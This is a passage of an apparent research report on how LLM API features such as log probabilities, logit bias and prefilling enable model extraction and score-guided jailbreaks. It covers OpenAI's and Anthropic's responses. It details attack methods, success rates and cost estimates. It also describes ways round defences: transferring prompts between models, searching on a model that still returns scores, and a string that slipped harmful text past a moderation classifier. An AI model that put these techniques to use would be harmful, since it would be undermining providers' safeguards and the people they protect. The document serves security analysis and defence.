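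Attackers who want full outputs, for instance to reconstruct prompts, could also get them with less work. Once someone has mapped a model's output space, about *h* logits are enough to calculate all the others. In the five-token example, the first two logits for any prompt determine the remaining three. With 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, this cuts the work for each further output by a factor of about 24. Finlayson and colleagues point out that one person could map the space and publish the result for everyone else. The map would go out of date as soon as the provider retrained the last layer.

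The change also affected legitimate users. The developer who noticed it on March 3 had been using large biases to fill the list of log probabilities with only the tokens of interest, such as a classifier's permitted labels. Without those biases, a label can still be missing from a 20-token list if 20 other tokens are more likely.

Auditors also lost a cheap tool for identifying models and detecting changes to them. Finlayson and colleagues had shown that a model's output space can identify it. Using a small open-weight model saved at many points during training, they could match an output to the exact version that produced it. If a commercial model's logits change but its output space doesn't, the provider has probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If both change, the provider has probably retrained the whole model. The same test could expose a company selling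 someone else's open-weight model as its own. Finlayson and colleagues thought these uses outweighed the harm and saw no need for providers to change their APIs.

### The defences they didn't choose

Removing logit bias would have been the surest API change to prevent model extraction. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it, and Carlini and colleagues say that providers who had never offered it, including Anthropic, weren't vulnerable. They warn that unrestricted temperature and top-k settings might also leak logits, but they didn't test this.

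Removing logit bias would affect customers who use it for harmless purposes. As a compromise, Carlini and colleagues proposed a block-list, which would let customers forbid tokens but not promote them. A block-list would keep one of the main uses of logit bias and still stop the attack.

They also considered limiting the number of biased queries for each prompt, since an attacker needs at least *h* logits from every prompt. But an attacker can open many accounts, so the provider would have to pool and track everyone's queries, which is bad for privacy. Adding enough random noise to the logits would work, but it would also make the model less useful.

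Other proposals change the model instead of the API. A provider could add a nonlinear step inside the final layer, so that the outputs no longer lie in a low-dimensional space, or switch to an architecture without this bottleneck. Both are expensive. It costs less to add fake dimensions to the existing last layer. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden dimension of 1,024 instead of 768, with little effect on its predictions. This misleads an attacker about the model's size and leaves the API as useful as before.

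Separating logit bias from log probabilities was easy by comparison, and OpenAI had already done something similar. In 2023 it stopped customers from combining log probabilities with `echo`, a setting that returns the prompt along with the answer, but still allowed each on its own. The combination had revealed log probabilities for every token of the prompt, which would have made the extraction attack even cheaper.

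### Later work on what outputs reveal

Nobody appears to have extended the attack to a second layer of a production model. Later researchers have learned more about the last layer and found that an attacker needs little data to learn something about a model.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, examine the normalisation step that Carlini and colleagues could not exploit efficiently. Normalisation gives every hidden vector the same length, then stretches and shifts them all in the same fixed way. When *h* is 2, vectors of equal length form a circle, and *W* turns the circle into an ellipse. A real model's outputs therefore lie on the surface of an ellipse with thousands of dimensions, which is different for each model.

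To test this as a signature, they generated outputs from four open-weight models and measured how far each output lay from each model's ellipse. Each output was closest to the ellipse of the model that produced it, by several orders of magnitude. The method even distinguished Olmo 2, one of the four, from a version saved slightly earlier in its training.

An attacker who could fit the ellipse would know *W* up to a rotation, which roughly halves the number of unknowns. The researchers fitted the ellipse for a model with 1 million parameters and a hidden dimension of 64. The computing time grows with the sixth power of the hidden dimension, so a model with a dimension of 4,096 would take about 69 billion times as long. The researchers call extraction from production models infeasible with known methods, though they can't prove that no shortcut exists. That difficulty also makes the signature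 hard to forge. Anyone who has mapped a model's output space can invent numbers that fit it, but placing them on the ellipse requires the parameters.

The paper's cost estimate assumes that OpenAI's customers can use logit bias to look up any token's log probability, which stopped being true in March 2024. The method that uses only text output is slower, so correcting this assumption strengthens the paper's conclusion.

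In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues infer the number format in which a model computes its logits from a single API call. Their method doesn't use logit bias, so the 2024 changes don't affect it. A format with fewer bits can represent fewer values. Since log probabilities are logits minus a shared constant, the researchers search for a constant that, when added to all 20 log probabilities, gives values the format can represent. They report that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 use a 16-bit format. The method requires OpenAI's longer list of 20 log probabilities, though it reveals an engineering detail rather than a parameter.

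*What do your logits know?* (2026) examines how logits can leak information that a model has processed, rather than its weights. The researchers trained small classifiers to predict, from a model's highest logits, attributes that the query had not asked about. Classifiers given only the top 20 logits, as an API might return, were less accurate than those given more, but they still beat chance on many attributes. As few as 100 training examples could be enough.

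In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin asks providers to return log probabilities so that customers can notice unannounced changes, especially for open-weight and non-frontier models, where Chauvin says model stealing isn't a threat. This is clearly true of open-weight models, since anyone can download *W*. The argument is weaker for closed models behind the frontier, because their parameters are still secret and it assumes that nobody wants to steal them.

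## Log probabilities as a guide for jailbreaks

An attacker who wants to jailbreak a model usually has to change the prompt many times before one version works, and needs to know which changes helped. For example, a change might raise the chance that the model starts its answer with "Sure" from one in a million to one in ten thousand. Nearly every answer would still be a refusal, so the attacker couldn't tell from the text that the change had helped. If the API returns log probabilities and "Sure" is among the tokens listed, the attacker sees its log probability rise from −13.8 to −9.2 and keeps the change.

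The first word of a response matters because the model continues from what it has already written, and a refusal rarely follows "Sure, here is". But it is an imperfect guide to whether a jailbreak has worked. In *PAL*, Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024) steered GPT-3.5 Turbo towards fixed openings of this kind, and only 6 of their 37 successful jailbreaks repeated the exact target words. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) found that some prompts produced "Sure" followed by an answer to an unrelated request.

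### OpenAI's record up to mid-2024

OpenAI's older completions endpoint, where the customer sends a text and the model continues it, returned log probabilities. With the `echo` setting, it returned them for the prompt as well. This was especially useful to attackers, who could add the answer they wanted to the end of the prompt and read the probability of the whole answer from one response. In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) write that OpenAI removed log probabilities for the prompt "around September 2023", but they give no reason for the removal. In February 2024, Sitawarin and colleagues listed one exception, the older model text-davinci-003.

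OpenAI's removal of log probabilities in September 2023 took away information that some jailbreak attacks needed. One of the first papers to assume access to that information, by Lapid and colleagues, appeared the same month, so it is unclear which came first. OpenAI doesn't seem to have linked the removal to jailbreaks, and this report grades the connection "no evidence".

OpenAI's chat API launched in 2023 without log probabilities, and customers could reach GPT-4 only through it. On OpenAI's developer forum, a customer in *Is `logprobs` being deprecated, or will it eventually be available* asked whether the company was abandoning the feature. A user in *Logprobs are missing from the Chat endpoints* answered a similar question by quoting a statement, apparently OpenAI's, that it was "closing the last few remaining gaps" in the chat API, including log probabilities. According to a third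 thread, *Accessing logprob from API*, OpenAI repeated the promise in the opening keynote of DevDay, its developer conference. If the quoted statement is genuine, the chat API lacked log probabilities because it was unfinished, so the grade is "another reason stated".

OpenAI kept the promise in December 2023. The *Changelog* (2023) for its TypeScript library lists the new feature on December 17, and OpenAI published its guide to the feature on December 20. The guide and the announcement in *Logprobs in ChatCompletion?* both give a limit of five alternatives per position. By about March 2024, the limit was 20.

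The timing suggests that OpenAI was not very worried about score-guided jailbreaks when it added log probabilities. Zou and colleagues had published an automated jailbreak attack in July 2023, and in December Andriushchenko published a short paper on attacking GPT-4 with the returned probabilities. OpenAI then raised the limit on returned log probabilities to 20 after Sitawarin's and Hayase's groups had both published score-guided attacks in February 2024. In March it stopped logit bias from affecting the returned values, which hampered those two attacks, but the confirmed reason for that change was model extraction.

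In early 2024, Sitawarin and colleagues found that other companies differed in how many log probabilities they returned. GooseAI and an older Cohere endpoint returned them for the full vocabulary, Google's PaLM 2 returned five, and neither Google's newer Gemini API nor Anthropic returned any.

### What attackers did with the scores

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set. They wrote a prompt template by hand and used a program to make random changes to a string of tokens at the template's end. The program kept a change if it raised the log probability of a compliant first word. They allowed up to 10,000 rounds of changes and up to 10 fresh starts, though one was usually enough. GPT-4 graded the answers, and only a score of 10 out of 10 counted as a success.

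| Model | Template alone | Template and search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | Not needed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 96% |
| GPT-4o (custom template) | 72% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 0% | 100% |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | 0% | 100% |

(The search results include runs that began with a string that had already worked on an easier request.)

Each row covers a single model, so the table gives some idea of how much log probabilities helped. The template alone jailbroke GPT-3.5 Turbo, so withholding log probabilities would have made no difference. On GPT-4 Turbo and the Llama models, they made a very large difference. The GPT-4o row probably understates their value, because the researchers had also used log probabilities to refine the custom template. Their standard template never worked on GPT-4o, and adding the search helped little.

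The table compares the search with a fixed template, though, and an attacker who sees only text would also improve the template. For example, on R2D2, an open-weight model that its developers trained to resist this type of attack, the search raised the standard template's success rate only from 8% to 12%, while a differently designed template reached 90% with no search.

The grading seems sound, because a simple rule-based grader gave 94% for GPT-4 Turbo and 96% for GPT-4o, close to the results with GPT-4 as the grader. But Andriushchenko and colleagues warn that even a perfect score doesn't always mean the answer would be useful to an attacker.

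Sitawarin and colleagues compared their score-guided attack, PAL, with a text-only attack, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning). PAL does most of its searching on an open-weight model and uses the target's probabilities only to choose among the most promising candidates. It could send the target up to 25,000 queries per harmful request. In TAP, one model keeps rewriting the request and another grades the target's replies. The researchers read PAL's answers themselves and counted only those that were clearly harmful and would help the attacker.

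| Model | Attack | Success rate | Average queries per success | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | TAP | 80% | 23 | $1.34 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | PAL | 84% | 2,800 | $0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | TAP | 58% | 29 | $1.68 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | PAL | 74% | 6,100 | $0.88 |
| Llama-2-7B | TAP | 4% | 66 | $3.85 |
| Llama-2-7B | PAL | 48% | 10,700 | $1.54 |

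The comparison is fairest for the November version, because the researchers ran both attacks on it themselves. They took the other two TAP results from the TAP paper, which used a slightly different grading method. PAL had a modest lead on the November version, succeeding on 37 of 50 requests to TAP's 29.

PAL used about 200 times as many queries as TAP but cost roughly half as much, because most of its queries requested a single token, while TAP used GPT-4 to grade every reply. This comparison uses January 2024 prices, and cheaper graders would now shift it in TAP's favour. PAL should also be easier for a provider to detect, since it sends thousands of nearly identical requests rather than a few dozen varied ones.

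Hayase and colleagues tried a harder task, getting gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to write 574 harmful strings word for word. This kind of control matters when software acts on a model's output, because the attacker may need one precise command. They succeeded with 79.6% of the strings when spending at most 10 cents on each, and with 86.0% when the limit was 20 cents. About 28% of the strings needed no search, because the model tends to continue repetitions in its prompt. About 90% of the successful prompts worked again when retried.

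Access to the target model's probabilities was essential for this task, at least on open-weight models. When the researchers built prompts on one version of the Vicuna model and tried them on a smaller version, none produced the exact string. When they could also query the smaller version for probabilities, 38.8% did.

They also attacked OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free service that checks text for harmful content and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each type of harm. Using those scores, they found a single 20-token string in 2,000 requests that got 99.2% of harmful texts past the check, including texts they hadn't used in the search. About a third of the texts passed without the string. Attackers can therefore guide a search without token probabilities if the API returns some other number that changes gradually.

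PAL and Hayase's attack on GPT-3.5 both relied on logit bias to get the target token into the top five, so OpenAI's March 2024 change disrupted them. Andriushchenko and colleagues say it made both attacks "ineffective". Hayase and colleagues say that, as of May 2024, an attacker could still work out the probabilities with the slower method from *Language Model Inversion*, at much higher cost. Andriushchenko's attack didn't need logit bias, because the right wording was often enough to get "Sure" into the top 20. OpenAI lengthened the list around the same time, which presumably made this easier.

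### What it costs to do without the scores

An attacker who can't see probabilities can ask the same question many times and count how often the answer begins with "Sure". If the true probability is *p* and the attacker takes *n* samples, the standard error of that count, as a share of *n*, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Dividing this by *p* gives the relative error *e*. Solving for *n* then gives

$$n \approx \frac{1-p}{p\,e^2}$$

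For a relative error of 10%, the formula gives these numbers:

| Probability of "Sure" | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 99,900 |
| 0.000001 | About 100 million |

An API that returns log probabilities gives a similar answer in one query. The answer is approximate because the values vary between identical requests. Hayase and colleagues measured one prompt 1,000 times and found a standard deviation of 0.068 in the log probability of an eight-token string, which is an error of about 7% in the probability itself. A single query can therefore replace roughly 9,900 samples when *p* is 0.01.

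A search has to score many prompts. On an open-weight Llama 3 model, most of Andriushchenko's searches took fewer than 200 rounds when they started from a string that had worked before. Scoring 200 prompts by sampling would take nearly 2 million queries if the probability being estimated were 0.01. Sitawarin and colleagues paid about $1.45 for 25,000 short queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo, so 2 million would cost about $115 at that rate. Many attackers could afford that, but a provider could hardly miss the traffic. If the probability were one in a million, scoring a single prompt would take 100 million queries and cost about $5,800.

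An attacker rarely needs an error as small as 10%, so the task is somewhat easier than these figures imply. About 1,200 samples of each prompt are enough to tell a probability of 1% from one of 2% with reasonable confidence. Once the probability reaches 1%, the attacker may as well stop measuring and keep resending the prompt, since 100 tries give a 63% chance of at least one "Sure". Log probabilities help most early in a search, when success is too rare to turn up through repeated tries.

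Withholding log probabilities also adds far fewer queries to an attack if the provider keeps logit bias. Carlini and colleagues' methods for recovering logits from text alone take between about 4 and 10 queries per logit. Sitawarin and colleagues scored their prompts by the gap between the wanted token's logit and the highest logit among the other tokens, which is what such methods measure. Withholding log probabilities then raises the number of queries needed to score each token about tenfold instead of several thousandfold.

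### Scores borrowed from another model

An attacker can also run the search on a model that does return probabilities and try the result on one that doesn't. Andriushchenko and colleagues did this with Claude, for which Anthropic offered no log probabilities. They searched on GPT-4 and reused the resulting string. The table gives success rates for a single try, with the template divided between the system prompt and the user's message:

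| Claude model | Template alone | Template and string from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 92% | 90% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 70% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 96% |

The reported success rate for this attack on Claude 2.0 is 100%, but the template alone was enough to achieve it. Adding a string found using OpenAI's log probabilities made a large difference on three of the six models, Claude 3 Haiku, 3 Sonnet and 3.5 Sonnet, even though Anthropic had withheld its own log probabilities.

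Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus resisted the borrowed string even after 100 tries, though prefilling, which Anthropic still allowed, got past both. An attack therefore doesn't always transfer, and a provider gains some protection if its models differ enough from the ones attackers can use to search for such strings. Hayase and colleagues report that in 2023, Zou and colleagues transferred attacks from Vicuna to GPT-4 with 46% success, but to Claude with only 2%.

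Providers can't close this route by agreement among themselves, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all its probabilities.

### Attacks that use only text

TAP's grades take the place of the missing probability, since a vague or partial answer can score higher than a flat refusal. A grade is much cruder than a log probability, but it also measures something closer to what the attacker wants, because it covers the whole answer and not just its first word. Sitawarin and colleagues considered removing both log probabilities and logit bias from APIs as a defence. They concluded that this would make the APIs much less useful and "still would not stop the TAP or PAIR attacks". (PAIR is a simpler attack of the same kind.)

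They were right that such attacks would continue, but in early 2024 the attacks were often much weaker. TAP's 4% on Llama-2-7B is one example. On GPT-4 Turbo, Andriushchenko and colleagues list 59% as the best earlier result, from a version of TAP, compared with 96% for their own search. That gap is approximate because the 59% comes from a different set of requests and a different judge. If a provider had a well-trained model and faced only TAP, withholding log probabilities would have been a worthwhile defence.

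However, another text-only attack did better than TAP. Andriushchenko and colleagues also list results from Zeng and colleagues (2024), who had a model rewrite each request as a persuasive appeal. This succeeded on 92% of requests against Llama-2-7B with ten tries per request, and on 46% with one try. It also succeeded on 92% against GPT-4, but on 0% against Claude 2.0. Llama-2-7B had looked almost immune to text-only attacks because the researchers had tested it with TAP, which happened to work poorly on it.

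Researchers have continued to develop text-only methods. *Turning Logic Against Itself* (2025) describes a two-stage attack that rewords the harmful request with the help of another model. Neither stage uses the target's probabilities.

The strongest evidence on more recent models comes from Nasr and colleagues' search attack, which was guided only by a judge's grades. It succeeded against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini in most scenarios, typically in fewer than 60 queries. The attacks were prompt injections, so the success rates don't apply directly to requests for harmful information. But in both cases the attacker has to decide which version of a prompt came closer to working, and the grades were enough for that in these tests.

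Withholding log probabilities therefore hinders score-guided attacks but does not stop jailbreaks in general. It most hinders someone who needs an exact string from one particular model, because transferred prompts seldom produce one and sampling is very expensive. Someone who wants any usable answer to a harmful question is hindered much less, because they can reword the request, have a judge model grade the replies, or reuse a prompt from another model.

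It is less certain how much log probabilities would help an attacker today. The direct comparisons all use models from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since had time to train newer models against both kinds of attack. Outsiders can't make the same comparison on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, because it doesn't support log probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026).

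## OpenAI's reasoning models and the settings they refuse

OpenAI withholds log probabilities on GPT-6 Astra under a rule that it has applied, in changing forms, since it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The rule covers more than log probabilities. While one of these models is reasoning, customers can't change its temperature or top-p either. On the early models they also couldn't use logit bias or OpenAI's two repetition penalties. (The frequency penalty makes a token less likely the more often it has already appeared, and the presence penalty makes it less likely once it has appeared at all.)

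Since late 2025, some models have accepted several of these settings again, but only when the customer sets reasoning effort to "none", so that the model answers without hidden working. In this table, a setting counts as accepted if the server doesn't return an error:

| Models | Temperature and top-p | Log probabilities | Repetition penalties and logit bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, o3, o4-mini, GPT-5 | Fixed at the default | Refused | Refused |
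| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Only at "none" | Only at "none" | Penalties accepted at "none", according to a user; logit bias unclear |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 | Probably only at "none" | Probably only at "none" | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only at "none" | Only at "none" | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Refused | Refused | Unclear |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Probably refused | Probably refused | Unclear |

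### From o1 to GPT-5

Microsoft's guide for its cloud customers, *Azure OpenAI reasoning models*, has the clearest list of the settings that OpenAI's models from o1 to GPT-5 don't support: temperature, top-p, the presence and frequency penalties, log probabilities, logit bias and `max_tokens`. OpenAI replaced `max_tokens`, an old limit on the length of an answer, with a limit that counts the hidden reasoning as well as the visible text.

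For temperature, "unsupported" meant fixed at 1. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, users in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, found that the server rejected any other value, as it had on earlier reasoning models. One customer reported trying 0.1 on GPT-5 nano and getting the error "Only the default (1) value is supported." Top-p apparently worked the same way.

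Many developers learned of the rule when their programs stopped working. In *GPT-5 update Documentation Errors*, written a few days after the launch, a user complained that OpenAI's reference pages didn't show which models rejected the temperature setting. Another customer went back to GPT-4.1 and wrote that losing the setting "broke our code, quite unexpectedly".

OpenAI has scheduled o1 and o4-mini for shutdown in October 2026, and o3 and GPT-5 for December. The models with the strictest version of the rule are therefore being retired, although OpenAI's newest models are again almost as strict.

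### The exception for effort "none"

OpenAI quietly relaxed the rule with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. One forum user who got log probabilities from GPT-5.1 remarked that OpenAI hadn't listed the change among the model's new features.

According to OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-5.2*, the model supports temperature, top-p and log probabilities only when reasoning effort is "none". On both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, requests that use these parameters at any other effort return an error. On the original GPT-5 models, such requests return an error at every effort. OpenAI later documented the same rule for GPT-5.4 as for GPT-5.2.

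On GPT-5.2, "none" was also the default, so customers who left the effort setting alone could use all three controls. GPT-5.5 has "none" too, but its default is medium, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*. In the forum thread *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, a user reports that a program which sends a temperature and no effort setting works on GPT-5.4 and fails on GPT-5.5. To the developer this looks like a new restriction, but the rule seems to be unchanged and only the default has moved. (The same user found that models at "none" also accept both repetition penalties, which OpenAI hadn't documented.)

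GPT-5.6 is the least certain case. OpenAI says its default is also medium, and the rule probably holds for it too, since it holds for GPT-6 and seems to hold for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove temperature, top-p and log probabilities from any request whose reasoning effort isn't "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so customers can't use any of the three controls on those two models.

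OpenAI has since released two newer models, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's frontier model and its model for everyday work. Neither accepts the setting "none", so neither will return log probabilities unless OpenAI has changed the rest of the rule for them.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 guide suggests reasoning effort, verbosity (how wordy the answer is) and a cap on the answer's length as substitutes. These settings change how much the model thinks and writes, but they don't show the customer how confident it was. OpenAI advises customers moving to GPT-6 Astra or 6.1 Sol to replace a reasoning effort of "none" with "low".

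The exception had suited many customers who wanted log probabilities. OpenAI recommends "none" for voice products, fast information retrieval and classification, and the standard use of log probabilities is to sort items by the model's confidence. Those customers can still use GPT-6 Luna, but not the strongest models.

### Faults that looked like limits

Some failures that developers reported in 2026 were probably bugs. The error code returned with each failed request helps to distinguish bugs from deliberate refusals. A code in the 400s means the server rejected the request, while a code in the 500s means something went wrong on the server.

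In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer asked whether OpenAI was dropping log probabilities from GPT-5.2, because requests that had worked a few days earlier now failed with a server error. A second user tested four models and couldn't reproduce that exact failure. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 all returned the log probability of the chosen token. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives per position, the most the user requested. The other three models returned a 500 error when the user requested two or more alternatives.

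The drop from 20 alternatives to one looks much more like a fault than a deliberate restriction. OpenAI's rule allows log probabilities when reasoning effort is set to "none", and GPT-5.1 handled the same request. According to a later post, GPT-5.4 had begun to return 20 alternatives, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini still failed. If OpenAI had wanted to limit the list, it would presumably have sent an error message that mentioned the limit.

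OpenAI's deliberate refusals do come with error messages, and the thread quotes two. The first has code 400 and reads "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models"; the user associates it with the GPT-5 series. The second has code 403, which means that the customer lacks permission, and reads "You are not allowed to request logprobs from this model". The user doesn't name a model that returned it. This second message suggests that OpenAI can also withhold log probabilities on grounds unrelated to reasoning, but it doesn't show what they are.

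Another user in the thread suspected that OpenAI accepts temperature and top-p on GPT-5.1 and later but ignores them and fixes top-p at 0.98, though nobody there demonstrated this. A developer can test this for temperature by sending one prompt many times at temperature 0 and many times at 1. If the answers vary just as much at 0, the server is ignoring the setting.

In *Top_p problem when running gpt-5.2 API*, a customer who had never set top-p kept getting an error saying that GPT-5.2 didn't support it. The error disappeared when reasoning effort was set to "none". Users in that thread and in *GPT 5.2 not working with reusable prompts in responses api* linked the error to prompts saved on OpenAI's website, so the saved prompt was probably sending a top-p value that the customer couldn't see. One reply called it a known issue, and a later one said that customers no longer needed a workaround.

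A handful of users made these reports, each based on a few requests, and OpenAI may have fixed the remaining faults since. The reports are good evidence that a model returned log probabilities on some day in 2026, but poor evidence of what OpenAI intended.

### Why a reasoning model might need fixed settings

In its instructions for GPT-5.2 and GPT-6, OpenAI tells customers which settings to leave out but doesn't say why. A forum user who looked for a justification in 2025 couldn't find one. OpenAI's documentation does give security reasons for other measures. OpenAI pads streamed answers with random characters to hinder eavesdroppers who might learn something from the size of each piece, and it describes one of its limits on reusing hidden reasoning as a safeguard "against distillation". Its silence about the sampling settings is therefore weak evidence that security wasn't the main reason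 for restricting them.

An engineering explanation fits the refusal of temperature and top-p settings well. A reasoning model writes out long chains of reasoning during training, which reinforces the ones that lead to correct answers. If the model wrote them all at one temperature, its probabilities would suit that temperature and might suit others badly.

Small errors also add up over a long text. OpenAI says its models may generate anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Suppose that at temperature 1 each token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a mistake that ruins the argument. Over 10,000 tokens, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 10%. If a higher temperature raises the risk per token to 1 in 10,000, the chance becomes 63%. (These rates are invented to show the effect. A low temperature might do harm in a different way, by making the model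 repeat itself, as GPT-2 did for Holtzman and colleagues.)

The penalties and logit bias raise a similar problem. A proof or calculation has to repeat symbols and numbers, and a frequency penalty would push the model away from them. Using logit bias to ban a word from the answer would also ban it from the model's reasoning.

This would explain why OpenAI allows customers to set temperature and top-p when reasoning is turned off. It doesn't explain why OpenAI fixes them for the whole response, when it could presumably fix them only for the hidden reasoning and let customers choose them for the answer. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI refuses to return log probabilities, which only describe what the model did.

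The refusal to return log probabilities has a separate explanation. The probability of the visible answer depends on reasoning the customer can't see, so a customer might well misread it, as in the earlier yes-or-no example. The number would still be correct, and OpenAI could have published it with a warning. But these log probabilities would be a poor measure of confidence, which was a sensible reason to leave them out.

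Hidden reasoning can't explain why gpt-5-chat-latest, a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI sold for chat, refused log probabilities, because that model didn't reason. A user who tried its settings one by one found that it accepted temperature, top-p, both penalties and logit bias, but not log probabilities. It also refused tools and structured outputs, so OpenAI may not have built these features for a model meant mainly for chat. According to code that a user posted in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, logit bias worked on it only at certain values of temperature and top-p, which also suggests that the product was unfinished.

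Preventing copying explains part of the rule. Log probabilities are returned alongside their tokens, so providing them for the hidden reasoning would reveal it. The explanation is weaker for the visible answer, because OpenAI returns log probabilities when reasoning effort is set to "none". In its GPT-5.2 guide, OpenAI advises customers who use that setting to ask the model to outline its steps before answering. Those steps appear in the visible answer, where customers can request a log probability for every token. A rival could learn from the steps and their log probabilities, although the reasoning would probably be worse than the hidden reasoning.

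Defence against jailbreaks fits the timing of o1 but not what OpenAI did afterwards. Researchers had published score-guided attacks in February 2024, seven months before o1. But OpenAI continued to return log probabilities from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, restored them on GPT-5.1, and made "none" the default reasoning effort on GPT-5.2. It is unlikely to have done this if its main aim was to stop score-guided jailbreaks. On the scale used earlier, the link between these attacks and the effort rule is rated "no evidence".

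There is a somewhat stronger case that OpenAI refused logit bias from o1 to GPT-5 as a security measure. Model extraction depends on logit bias, Carlini and colleagues had reported their attack to OpenAI less than a year before o1, and OpenAI has given no other reason for the refusal. The security explanation only just qualifies as "plausible from timing and fit", because the engineering explanation accounts for the refusal of logit bias equally well.

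It is harder to tell why OpenAI dropped the "none" setting from GPT-6 Astra onward. OpenAI may have found that these models work better, or more safely, when they always reason, in which case customers lost log probabilities as a side effect. It may also have wanted to withhold log probabilities.

### What the rule does to attackers

The rule does almost nothing to prevent a score-guided search on a model with a "none" setting. An attacker can turn off GPT-5.4's reasoning, request 20 log probabilities per token, and run the kind of search that Andriushchenko and colleagues ran on GPT-4 Turbo. If the search succeeds, the attacker gets an answer without using the reasoning mode. That answer may be worse than one written after reasoning, but the difference matters mainly for hard technical questions.

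The search might not succeed. OpenAI sells the two modes as one model, so both presumably use the same parameters, with the same safety training. But the model may have learned to recognise disguised requests partly by reasoning about them. If so, turning reasoning off would weaken its refusals even against an attacker who sees only text, and log probabilities would be a further advantage.

Attackers could also develop a prompt at "none" and then use it with reasoning on. Some prompts work even across models from two companies, and two modes of one model should have more in common. With reasoning on, however, the model generates hundreds or thousands of hidden tokens before the first visible word, and it may detect the attack in the process. A high probability of "Sure" at "none" could therefore poorly predict how the model responds after reasoning.

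The attack studies of 2024 can't settle this, because the models they used had no such setting. A simple experiment would be to take one model that supports "none", run the same search with and without log probabilities, and then retry the successful prompts at low and high effort. The first comparison would measure how much log probabilities help an attacker, and the second would show how far a weakness in one mode carries over to the other.

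On models without the "none" setting, an attacker who wants probabilities has to estimate them by sampling, and reasoning makes each sample expensive. OpenAI bills hidden reasoning as output, which costs $40 per million tokens on GPT-6.2 Astra. At 300 reasoning tokens per try, one sample costs 1.2 cents. Estimating a probability of 1% fairly precisely takes 9,900 samples, which would cost $119 per prompt. The same number would have cost 57 cents at the price Sitawarin and colleagues paid for short queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo. A looser estimate from 1,200 samples would still cost about $14 per prompt, and a search may have to score hundreds of prompts.

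That is an obstacle to this method, but an attacker can get around it by searching on GPT-6 Luna, which still returns log probabilities at the "none" setting. The resulting prompts can then be tried on Astra, though they may not work there. Attacks that use only the model's text output don't need log probabilities. GPT-5 Mini returned no log probabilities at any setting, but the judge-guided search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against the undefended model in most scenarios.

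## Prefilling at Anthropic: the attack, the removal and the gaps

A score-guided attacker may send thousands of queries to find a prompt that makes a model begin its answer with "Sure". On Anthropic's API, an attacker could simply prefill Claude's answer with that word. Andriushchenko and colleagues used this method in 2024 and reported a 100% success rate on all seven Claude models they tested, though one model's figure is doubtful. Anthropic stopped accepting prefills starting with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It publicly linked this change to misuse, whereas OpenAI never explained its rules on sampling and log probabilities.

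### How refusals depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly teaches a model how to begin an answer, rather than how to avoid harmful content throughout it. They call this shallow safety alignment.

The probability of a harmful answer *h* to a request *x* is the probability of its first token, *h*<sub>1</sub>, times the probability of everything after it:

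$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\,P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can make this product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. Suppose a model starts to comply once in 1,000 tries, but continues nine times out of ten once it has started. An attacker who only sends the request gets a harmful answer with probability 0.0009. Prefilling the first token sets the first factor to 1, which raises the probability to 0.9.

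Qi and colleagues looked for this pattern in two open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They compared the safety-trained version of each with its base version, which was trained only to continue text. They used 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 judged the answers.

The safety-trained models refused in stock phrases. Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. When the researchers prefilled the base models' answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had presumably learned from ordinary writing that people who open with an apology seldom go on to help. A model can therefore look almost as safe as a safety-trained one by learning only an opening phrase.

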